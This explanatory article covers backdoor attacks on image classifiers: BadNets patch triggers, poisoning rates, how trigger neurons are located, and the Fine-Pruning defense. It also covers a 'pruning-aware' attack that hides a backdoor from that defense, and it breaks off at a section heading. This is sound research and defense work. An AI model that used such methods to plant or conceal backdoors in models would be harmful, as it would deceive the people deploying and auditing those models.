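# How image classifiers learn and internally encode stamped patch triggers

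## How a stamped patch gets into a classifier and how its effects are measured

A backdoor attack teaches an image classifier a hidden rule in addition to the one its owner wants. The attacker pastes a small fixed pattern, called a patch trigger or stamp, onto some of the training images and relabels them as a chosen class, the target class. A network trained on this mixture classifies ordinary photographs about as well as any other network, but it assigns the target class to almost any image with the stamp. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the first patch attack of this kind. Later research has repeatedly found that networks often learn the stamp sooner than the real task and that a few neurons often encode it, and defenses rely on both findings.

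### From pixels to probabilities

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, including airplane, cat, frog and truck. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 pixels in total, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.

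A convolutional network processes these numbers with filters, which are small blocks of adjustable weights. In an example from the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), a filter covers 5 by 5 positions and all three colors, so it has 75 weights. The network slides the filter over the image. At each stop it multiplies the 75 weights by the 75 values underneath, sums the products and adds a constant. The filter makes 28 stops in each direction, which produces a 28 by 28 map of numbers called activations. One filter's map is a channel. Six filters give six channels, and the filters of the next layer slide over all six at once. Training tends to turn first-layer filters into detectors of edges and color contrasts, while deeper filters respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters. Strictly, a neuron is a single entry in such a map, but pruning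 researchers often use the word for a whole channel. Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and transformers have since taken over. Most of the evidence on trigger neurons comes from convolutional networks, and a channel with its own sliding filter is a feature of that design.

The last layer produces one score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. Krishna and Pratt (2026), in *Neural Networks and Backpropagation*, work through a three-class case in which a picture of a cat scores 3.2 for cat and 5.1 and −1.7 for the other two classes. The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, so the probabilities come out at 0.13, 0.87 and roughly zero. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label:

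loss = −ln(probability of the label)

For the cat, the loss is −ln 0.13, or 2.04. An untrained network spreads its probability about evenly over the classes, so with ten classes its loss starts near ln 10, about 2.3. The loss is close to zero when the network assigns the label a probability near 1.

Now suppose someone relabels the same cat picture with the class that scored 5.1. The loss drops to −ln 0.87, about 0.14, although no weight has changed. Loss measures how well the classifier's output agrees with the label in the file, so it can be low for a mislabeled image.

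Training lowers the loss in small steps. In each step, the network processes a batch of images, and the training algorithm adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the loss on that batch. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines an epoch as one full pass over the training set. With batches of 100, an epoch of CIFAR-10 takes 500 steps. A loss curve plots the average loss after each epoch.

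### Poisoning a tenth of CIFAR-10

Take an attacker who wants stamped images to come out as airplanes. The attacker picks 5,000 training images from the other nine classes, pastes the same 3 by 3 patch into the bottom right corner of each, and labels them all "airplane". Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the stamping step with a mask m that is 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere:

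stamped pixel = patch pixel where m = 1, original pixel where m = 0

Here m is 1 at 9 of the 1,024 positions, less than 1% of the image. A stamped frog still looks like a frog.

The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned images divided by the size of the training set. Here it is 5,000 / 50,000, or 10%. The proportion is higher within the target class, since the label "airplane" now covers 10,000 images and half of them are stamped frogs, ships and so on. Guo and colleagues call this proportion the class poisoning ratio, and here it is 50%. A training batch of 100 contains about ten stamped images on average, all of which pair the same nine pixels with the same label.

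The patch also affects little of the filter's output. Only 9 of the 784 stops of the 5 by 5 filter described above touch a patch that sits flush in the corner, and only one covers all of it. Frogs differ in pose, color and background, so a network needs many examples to learn what they share. The stamp, by contrast, is identical in every poisoned image (unless the training code crops or flips the images), and it always predicts the label "airplane".

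A feature like this is called a shortcut because it predicts the training label without any of the features that the task is meant to teach. The term comes from research on accidental shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes cases such as a network that recognizes cows only on grass. Its closest match to a stamp is a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The classifier had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

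The network learns the stamp shortcut alongside the intended rule, whereas the grass shortcut can replace that rule. Most training cows stand on grass, so a network that uses grass to identify them has less reason to learn about the cows themselves. The stamp appears on only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images, so the network has to learn the real task to reduce its loss on the other 45,000.

### Why both scores can be high

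Researchers report two numbers for a backdoored network. Clean accuracy is the share of unstamped test images that it classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of stamped test images that it assigns to the target class. Guo and colleagues exclude images of the target class from the ASR, which leaves 9,000 test images for CIFAR-10. If those images were included, a network with no backdoor would have an ASR close to 10% just from classifying them correctly.

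*Prompting the Unseen* (2024) gives typical values for a ResNet18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. With a BadNets patch, its clean accuracy was 93.6% and its ASR was 100%, while a clean network's accuracy was 93.7%. The backdoored network therefore classifies 9,360 of 10,000 unstamped test images correctly, ten fewer than the clean network, and assigns all 9,000 stamped non-airplane images to the target class. Clean accuracy can stay high despite the backdoor because no image in the ordinary test set carries the stamp, so the hidden rule causes no errors there. Geirhos and colleagues make the more general point that testing on images from the same source as the training images cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution.

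A backdoor can slightly reduce clean accuracy. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, trained networks at a 10% poisoning rate alongside twins with the same recipe and random seed but at most ten poisoned images. Over eleven seeds, the poisoned networks were 2.06 percentage points less accurate than the twins, which averaged 93.71%. Researchers can easily detect this difference of about 200 test images in a careful experiment. But a user who downloads a single model has no twin to compare it with, and an accuracy just under 92% looks unremarkable.

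ASR also needs a baseline. A clean network with 93.7% accuracy makes 630 errors on the test set. Even if all of them were "airplane" predictions, they would make up 7% of the 9,000 images, assuming that the stamp itself causes no errors. So an ASR of a few percent after a defense is about what a network without a backdoor would show. A low ASR doesn't mean that the repaired network classifies stamped images correctly, because labeling a stamped frog as a truck also lowers the ASR. In *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defenses, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore add robust accuracy, the share of stamped images that the network assigns to their original class.

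The second common dataset is GTSRB, which has 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. It is an easier task than CIFAR-10. In BackdoorBench, the same architecture reaches 93.65% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 and 98.11% on GTSRB. A 10% poisoning rate on GTSRB means about 3,900 stamped training images.

### Who attacks and who can defend

Some attackers can supply data but have no control over training. They might post stamped images online and wait for somebody to collect them along with their labels. *Mithridates* (2023) treats such an attacker's effort as roughly proportional to the number of images, since platforms moderate uploads and collectors may cap what they accept from one source. By that standard, 5,000 images is a lot to slip in, and it is far more than many attacks need. In tests by Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*,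 four of six attacks came close to 100% ASR on CIFAR-10 at a rate of 0.5%, or 250 images. Wrong labels can expose the attack, because anyone who looks through the data can see that a stamped frog is not an airplane. Some attacks avoid this by stamping only images that already belong to the target class.

Other attackers control training itself or deliver the finished model. Gu and colleagues considered a user who pays an outside firm to train a network, or downloads one, and accepts it if its accuracy on held-out images is high enough. The attacker in this setting can poison the data, change the loss function or training settings, or write weights by hand. The original BadNets attack works mainly by poisoning the training set, so BackdoorBench classifies it as data poisoning.

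A defender's options depend on which of these situations applies. A defender who trains the model on data of doubtful origin can inspect and filter the images beforehand, track each image's loss during training and change the training procedure in response. This defender normally does not know whether any images are poisoned, how many are, or which ones. One option in this situation is isolation, which picks out probably poisoned images by a sign such as unusually low loss early in training.

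A defender who receives a finished model has no training images or loss curves. With access to the weights, they can run images through the network, record how each channel responds, and then retrain the network a little or disable suspicious channels (pruning). Many of these methods need a small set of trusted clean images. BackdoorBench gives several of them 5% of the training data, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. A defender who can only submit images and read the model's answers is limited to screening inputs and checking outputs.

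Both defenders can therefore use pruning, since whoever trains a model also ends up holding it. Only the defender who trains the model can use loss-based isolation, so it doesn't help against an attacker who delivers the model. These differences make results awkward to compare. *SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses, used no single threat model in its experiments because each defense had its own assumptions.

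### Two claims that need separate tests

Fast learning means that the average loss on stamped images falls earlier in training than the average loss on clean ones. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* reports this pattern for nine attacks on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning. For six of the nine, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. Isolating the poisoned images requires more than a difference in averages, because individual poisoned images must stand out from individual clean ones, including the many clean images that are easy to learn.

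The claim about few neurons is that, in the trained network, a small number of channels change their output strongly when the stamp appears and also help to produce the target class. A channel can react to the stamp without contributing to the target class, so researchers need to both measure its reaction and disable it to check that the ASR falls while clean accuracy stays high. A channel that passes both tests is a backdoor neuron.

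A pattern that is easy to learn may need only a simple detector, but that detector can still be spread over many channels. In many convolutional networks, the last layer computes the airplane score as a weighted sum over channels. Suppose the stamp raises this score by 10. One channel might contribute all 10, or 500 channels might contribute 0.02 each. Either way, a frog picture whose frog score was 5 points ahead of its airplane score is now 5 points behind. If the remaining classes are negligible, the airplane probability is about 99.3% and the loss on the label "airplane" is 0.007. Both networks could reach this loss in the first epoch, with loss curves that look identical. Disabling the single channel by pruning removes the backdoor from the first network, but disabling any ten of the 500 channels in the second still leaves the stamp adding 9.8 points.

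A network can also learn a concentrated backdoor slowly. Training code often crops images at random, and a crop can cut off a corner patch. The network then trains on a plain frog labeled "airplane", and the loss on that image stays high while the patch is missing. Over many epochs, the network may still develop one filter that matches the patch exactly. A defender who looked for low early loss would miss many of the poisoned images but could still remove the backdoor by pruning that filter's channel after training.

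## BadNets (2017): the first neurons found to respond only to the stamp

Gu and colleagues found parts of their backdoored networks that seemed to respond only to the stamp. These parts were in the first convolutional layer of the networks trained on handwritten digits and in the last convolutional layer of those trained on traffic signs.

### A bright pixel on handwritten digits

MNIST is a dataset of grayscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, in ten classes. The network was small, with 16 filters in its first convolutional layer, 32 in its second, and two fully connected layers after them. It reached 99.5% accuracy when trained on clean digits.

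The stamp was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor. They stamped copies of randomly chosen training images, gave the copies the attacker's labels and added them to the training set. In some runs they had to change the step size or batch size to make training converge, which only an attacker who controls training can do.

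BadNets tested two labeling schemes. In the single-target attack, stamped images of one digit take the label of another, and the experiment covered all 90 pairs. In the all-to-all attack, each stamped digit takes the label of the next one, so a stamped 3 becomes a 4. The all-to-all attack is harder to learn because a network that detects the stamp still has to recognize the digit to pick the label.

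Both attacks worked almost perfectly. Gu and colleagues counted errors on stamped images against the attacker's labels, so a low error means a successful attack. With the single pixel, the highest error on stamped images among the 90 pairs was 0.09%, for 1s relabeled as 5s. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above the clean network's. In the all-to-all attack, the backdoored network's error was 0.56% on stamped digits and 0.48% on clean ones, compared with 0.50% on clean digits for the clean network. A training set with 10% stamped images was enough. Larger shares further lowered the error on stamped images but raised it on clean ones.

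Gu and colleagues then plotted the first-layer filters of two all-to-all networks, one trained with the pixel and one with the pattern. Each network appeared to have filters dedicated to the stamp. A 5 by 5 filter could detect the single pixel if, for example, its center weight were 1, the eight weights around the center were −0.5 and the rest were 0. Over an isolated bright pixel of value 1, this filter outputs 1. In the middle of a pen stroke two pixels wide, five of the eight neighbors are also bright, so the output is 1 − 2.5, or −1.5. The network's activation function, ReLU, replaces this negative value with zero.

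Gu and colleagues identified these filters by their appearance and did not disable them to see whether the attack failed. The filters also can't be the whole backdoor in an all-to-all network, because later layers must combine the stamp with the digit to get the label.

### A sticker on a stop sign

The traffic-sign experiment used Faster R-CNN, a network that locates objects in a photograph and classifies them. Five convolutional layers process the whole image, and a second component proposes boxes that may contain a sign. The contents of each box are then classified by fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer below. The dataset had 8,612 images of US signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning.

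The stamp was a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. Gu and colleagues scaled it to the size of the sign in each photograph, but could not adjust for the sign's angle because they had no data on it. For each stamp, they trained one network to label stamped stop signs as speed limits, and another to give any stamped sign a randomly chosen wrong label.

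In the stop-sign attack, the clean network's error on unstamped signs was 10.0%. The backdoored networks' error was 10.7% with the square, 12.9% with the bomb and 9.8% with the flower, and they labeled 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stamped stop signs as speed limits, respectively. The bomb network's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 76.3%, down from the clean network's 88.3%, a larger drop than its average error suggests. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg reran the attack for their public code with slightly different training and test images. In that rerun, a clean network labeled fewer than 1.5% of stamped stop signs as speed limits, so the sticker alone did not cause the mislabeling. They also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note on it, and the backdoored network labeled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

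The random-label attack has no target class. With the yellow square on the sign, the backdoored network's accuracy was 1.3%, compared with 82.0% for the clean network. Guessing among three classes would give about 33%. To score so far below chance, the network has to identify the correct class and then output a different one. So this backdoor, like the all-to-all one, combines the stamp with the content of the image.

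### Detectors in the last convolutional layer

Gu and colleagues looked for dedicated first-layer filters in the traffic-sign networks and found none. They attributed this partly to the photographs, in which signs and their stickers appear at many sizes and angles, whereas the MNIST stamp always covers the same pixels. A single small filter can't match every version of a sticker. They suggested that the network might instead "build up" its sticker detector over several layers, from edges and patches of color.

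The explanation is plausible, but Gu and colleagues did not test it, for instance by training on signs of one fixed size. The two experiments also differ in other ways. The training example in their public code starts from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. If the original experiment did too, its first layer had edge and color filters from the start, which made a new filter for a yellow square less necessary.

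Gu and colleagues found the stamp-detecting neurons in the fifth and last convolutional layer, which has 256 channels. They averaged the layer's activations separately over clean and stamped images, then plotted the difference. The plot, from a network trained on the random-label attack, shows three distinct groups of neurons that respond to the stamp. Gu and colleagues report that these neurons fire if and only if the stamp is present, and that the stamp does not affect the layer's other neurons.

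That wording is stronger than the plot supports. The plot supports only the claim that the average response to the stamp is concentrated in a small part of this layer. Averages can't establish what happens on every image, because a neuron that fires strongly on one clean sign in a thousand could still have an average near zero on clean signs.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, found a related pattern in a different network. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on the German traffic signs of GTSRB with a small square as the trigger. Some of the 128 neurons in its last convolutional layer responded visibly to the square. To measure the change, they summarized the layer's activations in three ways:

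- the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values
- the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares
- the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute value

Adding the square raised the maximum of all three norms, and it raised the ℓ∞ norm most, which suggests a concentrated response. For example, if 100 activations all equal 1 and a stamp raises one of them to 11, the ℓ1 norm rises by 10% (from 100 to 110), the ℓ2 norm by about 48% (from 10 to 14.8), and the ℓ∞ norm by 1,000% (from 1 to 11). If the stamp instead raised all 100 activations by 0.1, which adds the same total, every norm would rise by 10%.

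Large activations imperfectly identify the neurons that matter to the attack. Pruning neurons by activation size lowered the attack success rate (ASR) only from 81.61% to 48.42% at the threshold that reduced clean accuracy less.

### Turning the neurons up

The activation maps don't show whether later layers use these neurons. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticize work on single neurons more generally for showing what a neuron responds to, often in a striking picture, and assuming that the network depends on that neuron.

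Gu and colleagues then sought to strengthen an attack on a hypothetical user who downloads the backdoored US network and adapts it to Swedish signs, which come in five classes. The user keeps the convolutional layers unchanged and retrains the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. The three groups of neurons therefore survive, and Gu and colleagues confirmed that these neurons still fire on stamped Swedish signs.

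The new layers were trained without stamped images, so they did not learn to associate the stamp with any particular class. The stamp still lowered the adapted network's accuracy, from 74.9% on clean signs to 61.6% on stamped ones, a gap of 13.3 points. For a Swedish network adapted from a clean US network, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%, a gap of 2.5 points.

This is probably because training changes each weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies. If a neuron outputs zero on every Swedish training image, its outgoing weights stay close to their random starting values. When a stamped sign then activates the neuron, those weights pass noise to the classifier.

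Next, Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of the three groups in the US network by a factor k, from 1 to 100. They then retrained the network on Swedish signs, producing a new Swedish network for each k.

| k | Accuracy on clean signs (%) | Accuracy on stamped signs (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
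| 30 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 24.8 |
| 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
| 70 | 60.8 | 32.8 | 28.0 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

Going from k = 1 to k = 20 cost 6.6 points on clean signs and 16.5 points on stamped ones. (The 25% drop in the abstract of *BadNets* fits the k = 20 network, whose accuracy on stamped signs is 25.1 points below that of the Swedish network without a backdoor. It doesn't describe the backdoor at its original strength.)

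This is better evidence than the activation map because Gu and colleagues changed the neurons and left the test images alone. If the later layers did not use these neurons, multiplying the neurons' input weights would not have changed accuracy. Accuracy fell, and it fell much further on stamped signs, so the neurons affect the output, mostly when the stamp is present.

The drop in accuracy on clean signs counts against the claim that the neurons respond only to the stamp. A neuron that stayed at zero on every clean sign, whatever the value of k, could not lower that accuracy. Either some clean Swedish signs already activated these neurons slightly, or the larger weights pushed the neurons over their activation threshold.

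The test also doesn't show how much of the backdoor depends on these neurons. Amplifying a neuron shows that it can affect the output, but the original 13.3-point gap might come partly from other neurons. Gu and colleagues didn't report multiplying the weights of an equal number of other neurons for comparison. They also measured a general loss of accuracy in a retrained network, so the result doesn't show that the same neurons made the original US network mislabel stamped signs. Testing that would require silencing the neurons and checking whether the attack still worked. Fine-Pruning (2018) turned this approach into a defense.

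### Later interventions

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a backdoor scanner that raises one neuron's activation while the network processes a clean image, and checks whether the score of one particular class jumps regardless of what the image shows. In tests on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, it detected more than 90% of the backdoored ones in most settings. Liu and colleagues warn that an ordinary neuron can pass the same check if it detects a strong feature of a class, so the scanner must also reconstruct a trigger that works on other images before it flags a model. The method relies on one neuron being enough to raise the target class's score, so it could miss a backdoor that needs several neurons together.

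Removing a feature gives a more direct answer. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) did this in transformers, where a feature need not line up with individual neurons. They subtracted each clean image's activations from those of its stamped copy and averaged the differences to get a direction, which is a particular mixture of many neurons. They then altered the weights so that the layers could no longer write anything along that direction. Across 33 models with patches and other kinds of trigger, the average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy went from 82.8% to 82.0%. Such tests are also needed for language models, since *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that how well a feature detects a trigger is "a poor guide to causality".

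Karayalçin and colleagues' results for patches also resemble the late detectors in the traffic-sign networks. A vision transformer splits the image into tiles and keeps a separate vector for each, plus an extra vector, the class token, which many models use for the final prediction. In a small transformer with a BadNets patch, adding the trigger direction to all the vectors activated the backdoor from the earliest layers, but adding it to the class token alone worked only in the last few. The patch information apparently stays in the tile vectors for most of the network and reaches the class token late. The researchers needed matched clean and stamped images to find the direction, so a defender could use the method only after discovering the trigger.

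## Fine-Pruning (2018): deleting neurons that stay silent on clean images

Without knowing what the stamp looks like, a defender who downloads a model can't search for the neurons that respond to it, but can still look for neurons that do nothing on ordinary images. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) built a defense on this idea in *Fine-Pruning*, starting from the activation maps in *BadNets*, in which the stamp activated neurons that clean images left almost silent. They call a neuron dormant when its output is zero. If a backdoor depends on neurons that are dormant on clean images, a defender can delete those neurons without seeing a stamped image, and should lose little accuracy.

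### Ranking channels by clean activity

With a set of trusted clean images, the defender takes four steps:

1. Run the clean images through the network and record the activations in the last convolutional layer.
2. Average each channel's activation over all the images.
3. Delete the channel with the lowest average, then measure accuracy on the clean images again.
4. Continue up the ranking until accuracy falls below a limit set in advance.

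Liu and colleagues prune only the last convolutional layer because deletions in later layers have a larger effect on the network's output.

This invented example uses a layer with ten channels. The network starts with 95% clean accuracy and a 100% attack success rate (ASR), and the defender will accept a drop in clean accuracy of up to four percentage points.

| Channel, in order of deletion | Mean activation on clean images | Mean activation on stamped images | Clean accuracy after deletion (%) | ASR after deletion (%) |
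|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 95 | 100 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 3.80 | 95 | 70 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 4.50 | 95 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 93 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 88 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.37 | not deleted | not deleted |

Liu and colleagues observed roughly three phases of pruning, and the table is modeled on them. Channels 1 to 5 respond to neither clean nor stamped images, so deleting them changes nothing. Channels 6 and 7 respond only to the stamp, and deleting them destroys the backdoor without lowering clean accuracy. From channel 8 onward, every deletion removes something the classifier needs for its real task. The defender stops after channel 9, when accuracy is seven points below its starting value.

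The defender sees only the two columns about clean images. They can't tell that the backdoor stopped working after channel 7 was deleted, so they have to keep deleting channels until accuracy on clean images drops.

### Faces, spoken digits and traffic signs

Liu and colleagues tested the procedure on three backdoored networks. The first recognizes 1,283 people from video frames. Its trigger is a particular pair of sunglasses, which they pasted onto the faces of 180 people whom they relabeled as the target person. The second, AlexNet, recognizes spoken digits from spectrograms (pictures of sound). Its trigger is a noise pattern that makes the network label each digit as the next one. The third is a traffic-sign detector of the kind used in *BadNets*. Its trigger is a Post-it note that makes it output a random wrong label.

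The sign attack has no target class, so Liu and colleagues defined its success differently:

ASR = 1 − (accuracy on stamped signs / accuracy on clean signs)

*Fine-Pruning* stopped pruning once clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%. By then, the attack success rate had dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for signs. The result for signs looks weak partly because any wrong label on a stamped sign counts as a success for the attacker. By this measure, even the clean detector in *BadNets* has an attack success rate of about 9% on signs stamped with the yellow square.

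*Fine-Pruning* removed neurons that stay silent on clean images, an experiment missing from *BadNets*. The attack then failed while the network kept most of its clean accuracy, so these backdoors depended on channels that clean images barely activate.

It is less clear that they depended on only a few channels. In all three networks, the ASR fell sharply only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's channels. In a 256-channel layer, like the one pruned in the speech network, that would be 174 to 210 channels.

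However, the number of deletions is a poor estimate of how many neurons carry the backdoor. It depends on where those neurons rank by activity on clean images, and many useless channels may be deleted before them. In the invented layer, the backdoor breaks after 70% of the channels are deleted, yet only two channels carry it. Earlier work on shrinking networks had found that many neurons can be removed without any loss of accuracy, and Liu and colleagues found the same.

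The sharpness of the fall doesn't show how many neurons carry the backdoor either. Suppose 50 channels each add 0.2 to the target class's score when the stamp appears, for a total of 10, and a typical stamped image needs 5 to change class. The ASR would hardly change as the first 20 channels were deleted, then collapse at around the 25th, even though no single channel mattered much. To count the backdoor neurons, Liu and colleagues would have had to delete channels in order of their response to the stamp and leave the useless ones in place. Their results support the narrower claim that the backdoor was among the channels that contribute little to the clean task.

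### Putting both behaviors on the same neurons

Liu and colleagues designed a "pruning-aware" attack for an attacker who expects this defense. The attacker first trains a clean network and deletes its dormant neurons, as the defender would, then trains the smaller network on the poisoned data. If the network can't learn both the real task and the backdoor, the attacker restores a neuron and trains again.

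The pruned network works but has fewer channels than the architecture the customer expects. So the attacker restores the deleted neurons with their original weights and lowers their biases (the constants added before the activation function) to keep them dormant. The defender's ranking puts these decoys first, and deleting them leaves the backdoor intact.

In the face network, about 84% of the last layer's neurons then stayed dormant on both clean and stamped images, and both activated the same remaining neurons. Pruning lowered the ASR only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. For speech, reducing the ASR to 13% now lowered clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. For signs, the ASR stayed high even as clean accuracy fell. Before any pruning, this protection lowered the ASR for signs from 99% to 90% and left the other two attacks about as successful as before.

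A shared neuron can carry both kinds of information because its output can vary in strength. It might output 1 on a clean face and 6 on a face with the sunglasses, and later layers can respond to the difference. The stamp might also suppress neurons that clean images normally activate. A backdoor can therefore work without separate neurons, although ordinary training tends to produce them. The pruning-aware attacker needs control over training, because someone who only uploads stamped images can't choose which neurons the network will use.

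### Why dormant neurons survive fine-tuning

A defender can also fine-tune the network, which means training it a little further on clean images, usually with smaller steps than in the original training. This is much faster than starting again. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet in under an hour, while training it from scratch can take more than six days.

They argue that fine-tuning has little effect on an ordinary backdoor because dormant neurons receive almost no gradient, the signal that tells the training algorithm how to change each weight. Take a neuron with input x, weights w and bias b, whose output passes to the next layer through another weight, v:

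output = max(0, w·x + b)

Training changes v in proportion to the neuron's output, so an image that produces zero output does not change v. If w·x + b is below zero, the image does not change w either, because a tiny adjustment to w would leave the output at zero and the loss the same. Fine-tuning on clean images therefore does not change a neuron that is dormant on all of them, and the neuron still fires on stamped images. A neuron that is only nearly dormant gets small or rare updates.

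Fine-pruning prunes the network first and then fine-tunes it. With an ordinary backdoor, pruning deletes the dormant trigger neurons and fine-tuning repairs the damage to clean accuracy. Pruning deletes only decoys when the attack is pruning-aware, but the neurons that carry this backdoor are active on clean images, so they receive gradients and fine-tuning can change them.

The full results give the ASR, with clean accuracy in parentheses, all in percent:

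| Network and attack | No defense | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100.0 (97.8) | 0.0 (97.8) | 0.0 (97.8) |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 99.8 (97.4) | 0.0 (97.8) | 0.0 (97.7) |
| Speech, ordinary | 77.0 (99.0) | 43.5 (99.0) | 2.0 (98.8) |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 78.0 (98.8) | 52.0 (98.8) | 0.0 (98.6) |
| Signs, ordinary | 99.1 (84.9) | 92.1 (85.7) | 28.8 (87.3) |
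| Signs, pruning-aware | 89.9 (82.0) | 41.9 (87.2) | 36.6 (87.4) |

As a defense, fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning in every row, and it never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

The results support the gradient argument less well. It fits the traffic signs, where fine-tuning alone barely weakened the ordinary backdoor but more than halved the ASR of the pruning-aware one. In the face network, however, fine-tuning alone eliminated the ordinary backdoor, although by this argument it should not have affected that backdoor's neurons. For speech, the pruning-aware backdoor survived fine-tuning better than the ordinary one, the reverse of the prediction. Liu and colleagues advise attackers who expect fine-tuning to use the ordinary attack, but their speech results contradict this.

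The argument covers only a dormant neuron's own weights, which is likely a gap. Fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, whose filters are active on clean images. This can change the dormant neuron's input on stamped images enough that it no longer fires. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether this happened in the face network.

### Patches that survived

Fine-pruning failed almost completely against a simple patch in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), where Li and colleagues compared it with their own defense. On CIFAR-10, with a BadNets patch and a 10% poisoning rate, the ASR was 100% before fine-pruning and 99.98% afterward, while clean accuracy fell from 85.43% to 82.14%. On GTSRB, fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by almost nine points and left the ASR at 99.57%. Li and colleagues kept deleting channels from the last convolutional layer until clean accuracy was lower than under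 the other defenses in the comparison, so too little pruning does not explain the failure.

The same first author had reported a similar failure earlier that year. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) measured an ASR of 99.73% after fine-pruning but only 17.18% after fine-tuning alone. This is strange because fine-pruning includes fine-tuning, and deleting channels first should not protect a backdoor this well. The two fine-tuning runs probably differed in some way. Li and colleagues suspect that image augmentation helped the run without pruning. Their random crops add black borders, which may resemble the black-and-white patch, so fine-tuning on these images with correct labels could teach the network to ignore the patch.

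Other groups got the opposite result. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, ran fine-pruning with only 500 clean images and reduced the ASR of a BadNets patch from 99.97% to 5.34%. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) reports even lower ASRs. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, found that fine-pruning partly succeeded on CIFAR-10 but almost completely failed on a 12-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives the ASR after fine-pruning in each test, in percent.

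| Source | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Attention Distillation* | 99.73 (WideResNet-16-1) | – | – |
| *Anti-Backdoor Learning* | 99.98 (WideResNet-16-1) | 99.57 (WideResNet-16-1) | 97.70 (ResNet-34) |
| Wu and Wang | 5.34 (ResNet-18) | – | – |
| *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense* | 1.47 (PreAct-ResNet18) | 0.05 (VGG19-BN) | – |
| *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning* | 25.31 (ResNet-18) | – | 93.98 (ResNet-34) |

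The low values on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence for dormant trigger neurons, because fine-tuning alone did nearly as well or better. Fine-tuning left an ASR of 11.70% at one step size and 2.95% at twice that size in Wu and Wang's test. In the 2023 test, it left 2.50%, compared with 1.47% for fine-pruning. The 2023 paper's GTSRB result is more convincing, because fine-tuning left the ASR at 30.37% and fine-pruning left it at 0.05%, so deleting channels apparently helped substantially. It helped far less against an all-to-all attack, where fine-pruning left an ASR of 69.48%.

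Fine-pruning's success also depends on how the backdoored network was trained. In the *TARE* experiments, Xu and colleagues counted a backdoor as cleared if its ASR fell to 5% or less. Fine-pruning and fine-tuning each cleared a BadNets patch in all 11 runs on a PreAct-ResNet18. Xu and colleagues then trained the backdoored networks again without ever reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With the same stamp and poisoning rate, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation together cleared 15 of 33 cases, down from 33 of 33. Against four attacks whose triggers spread over the whole image, the three defenses cleared 1 of 69. These differences fit the finding in *SoK*, from more than 3,000 experiments, that a defense's effectiveness varies substantially with the test setup.

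### Trigger channels that clean images also activate

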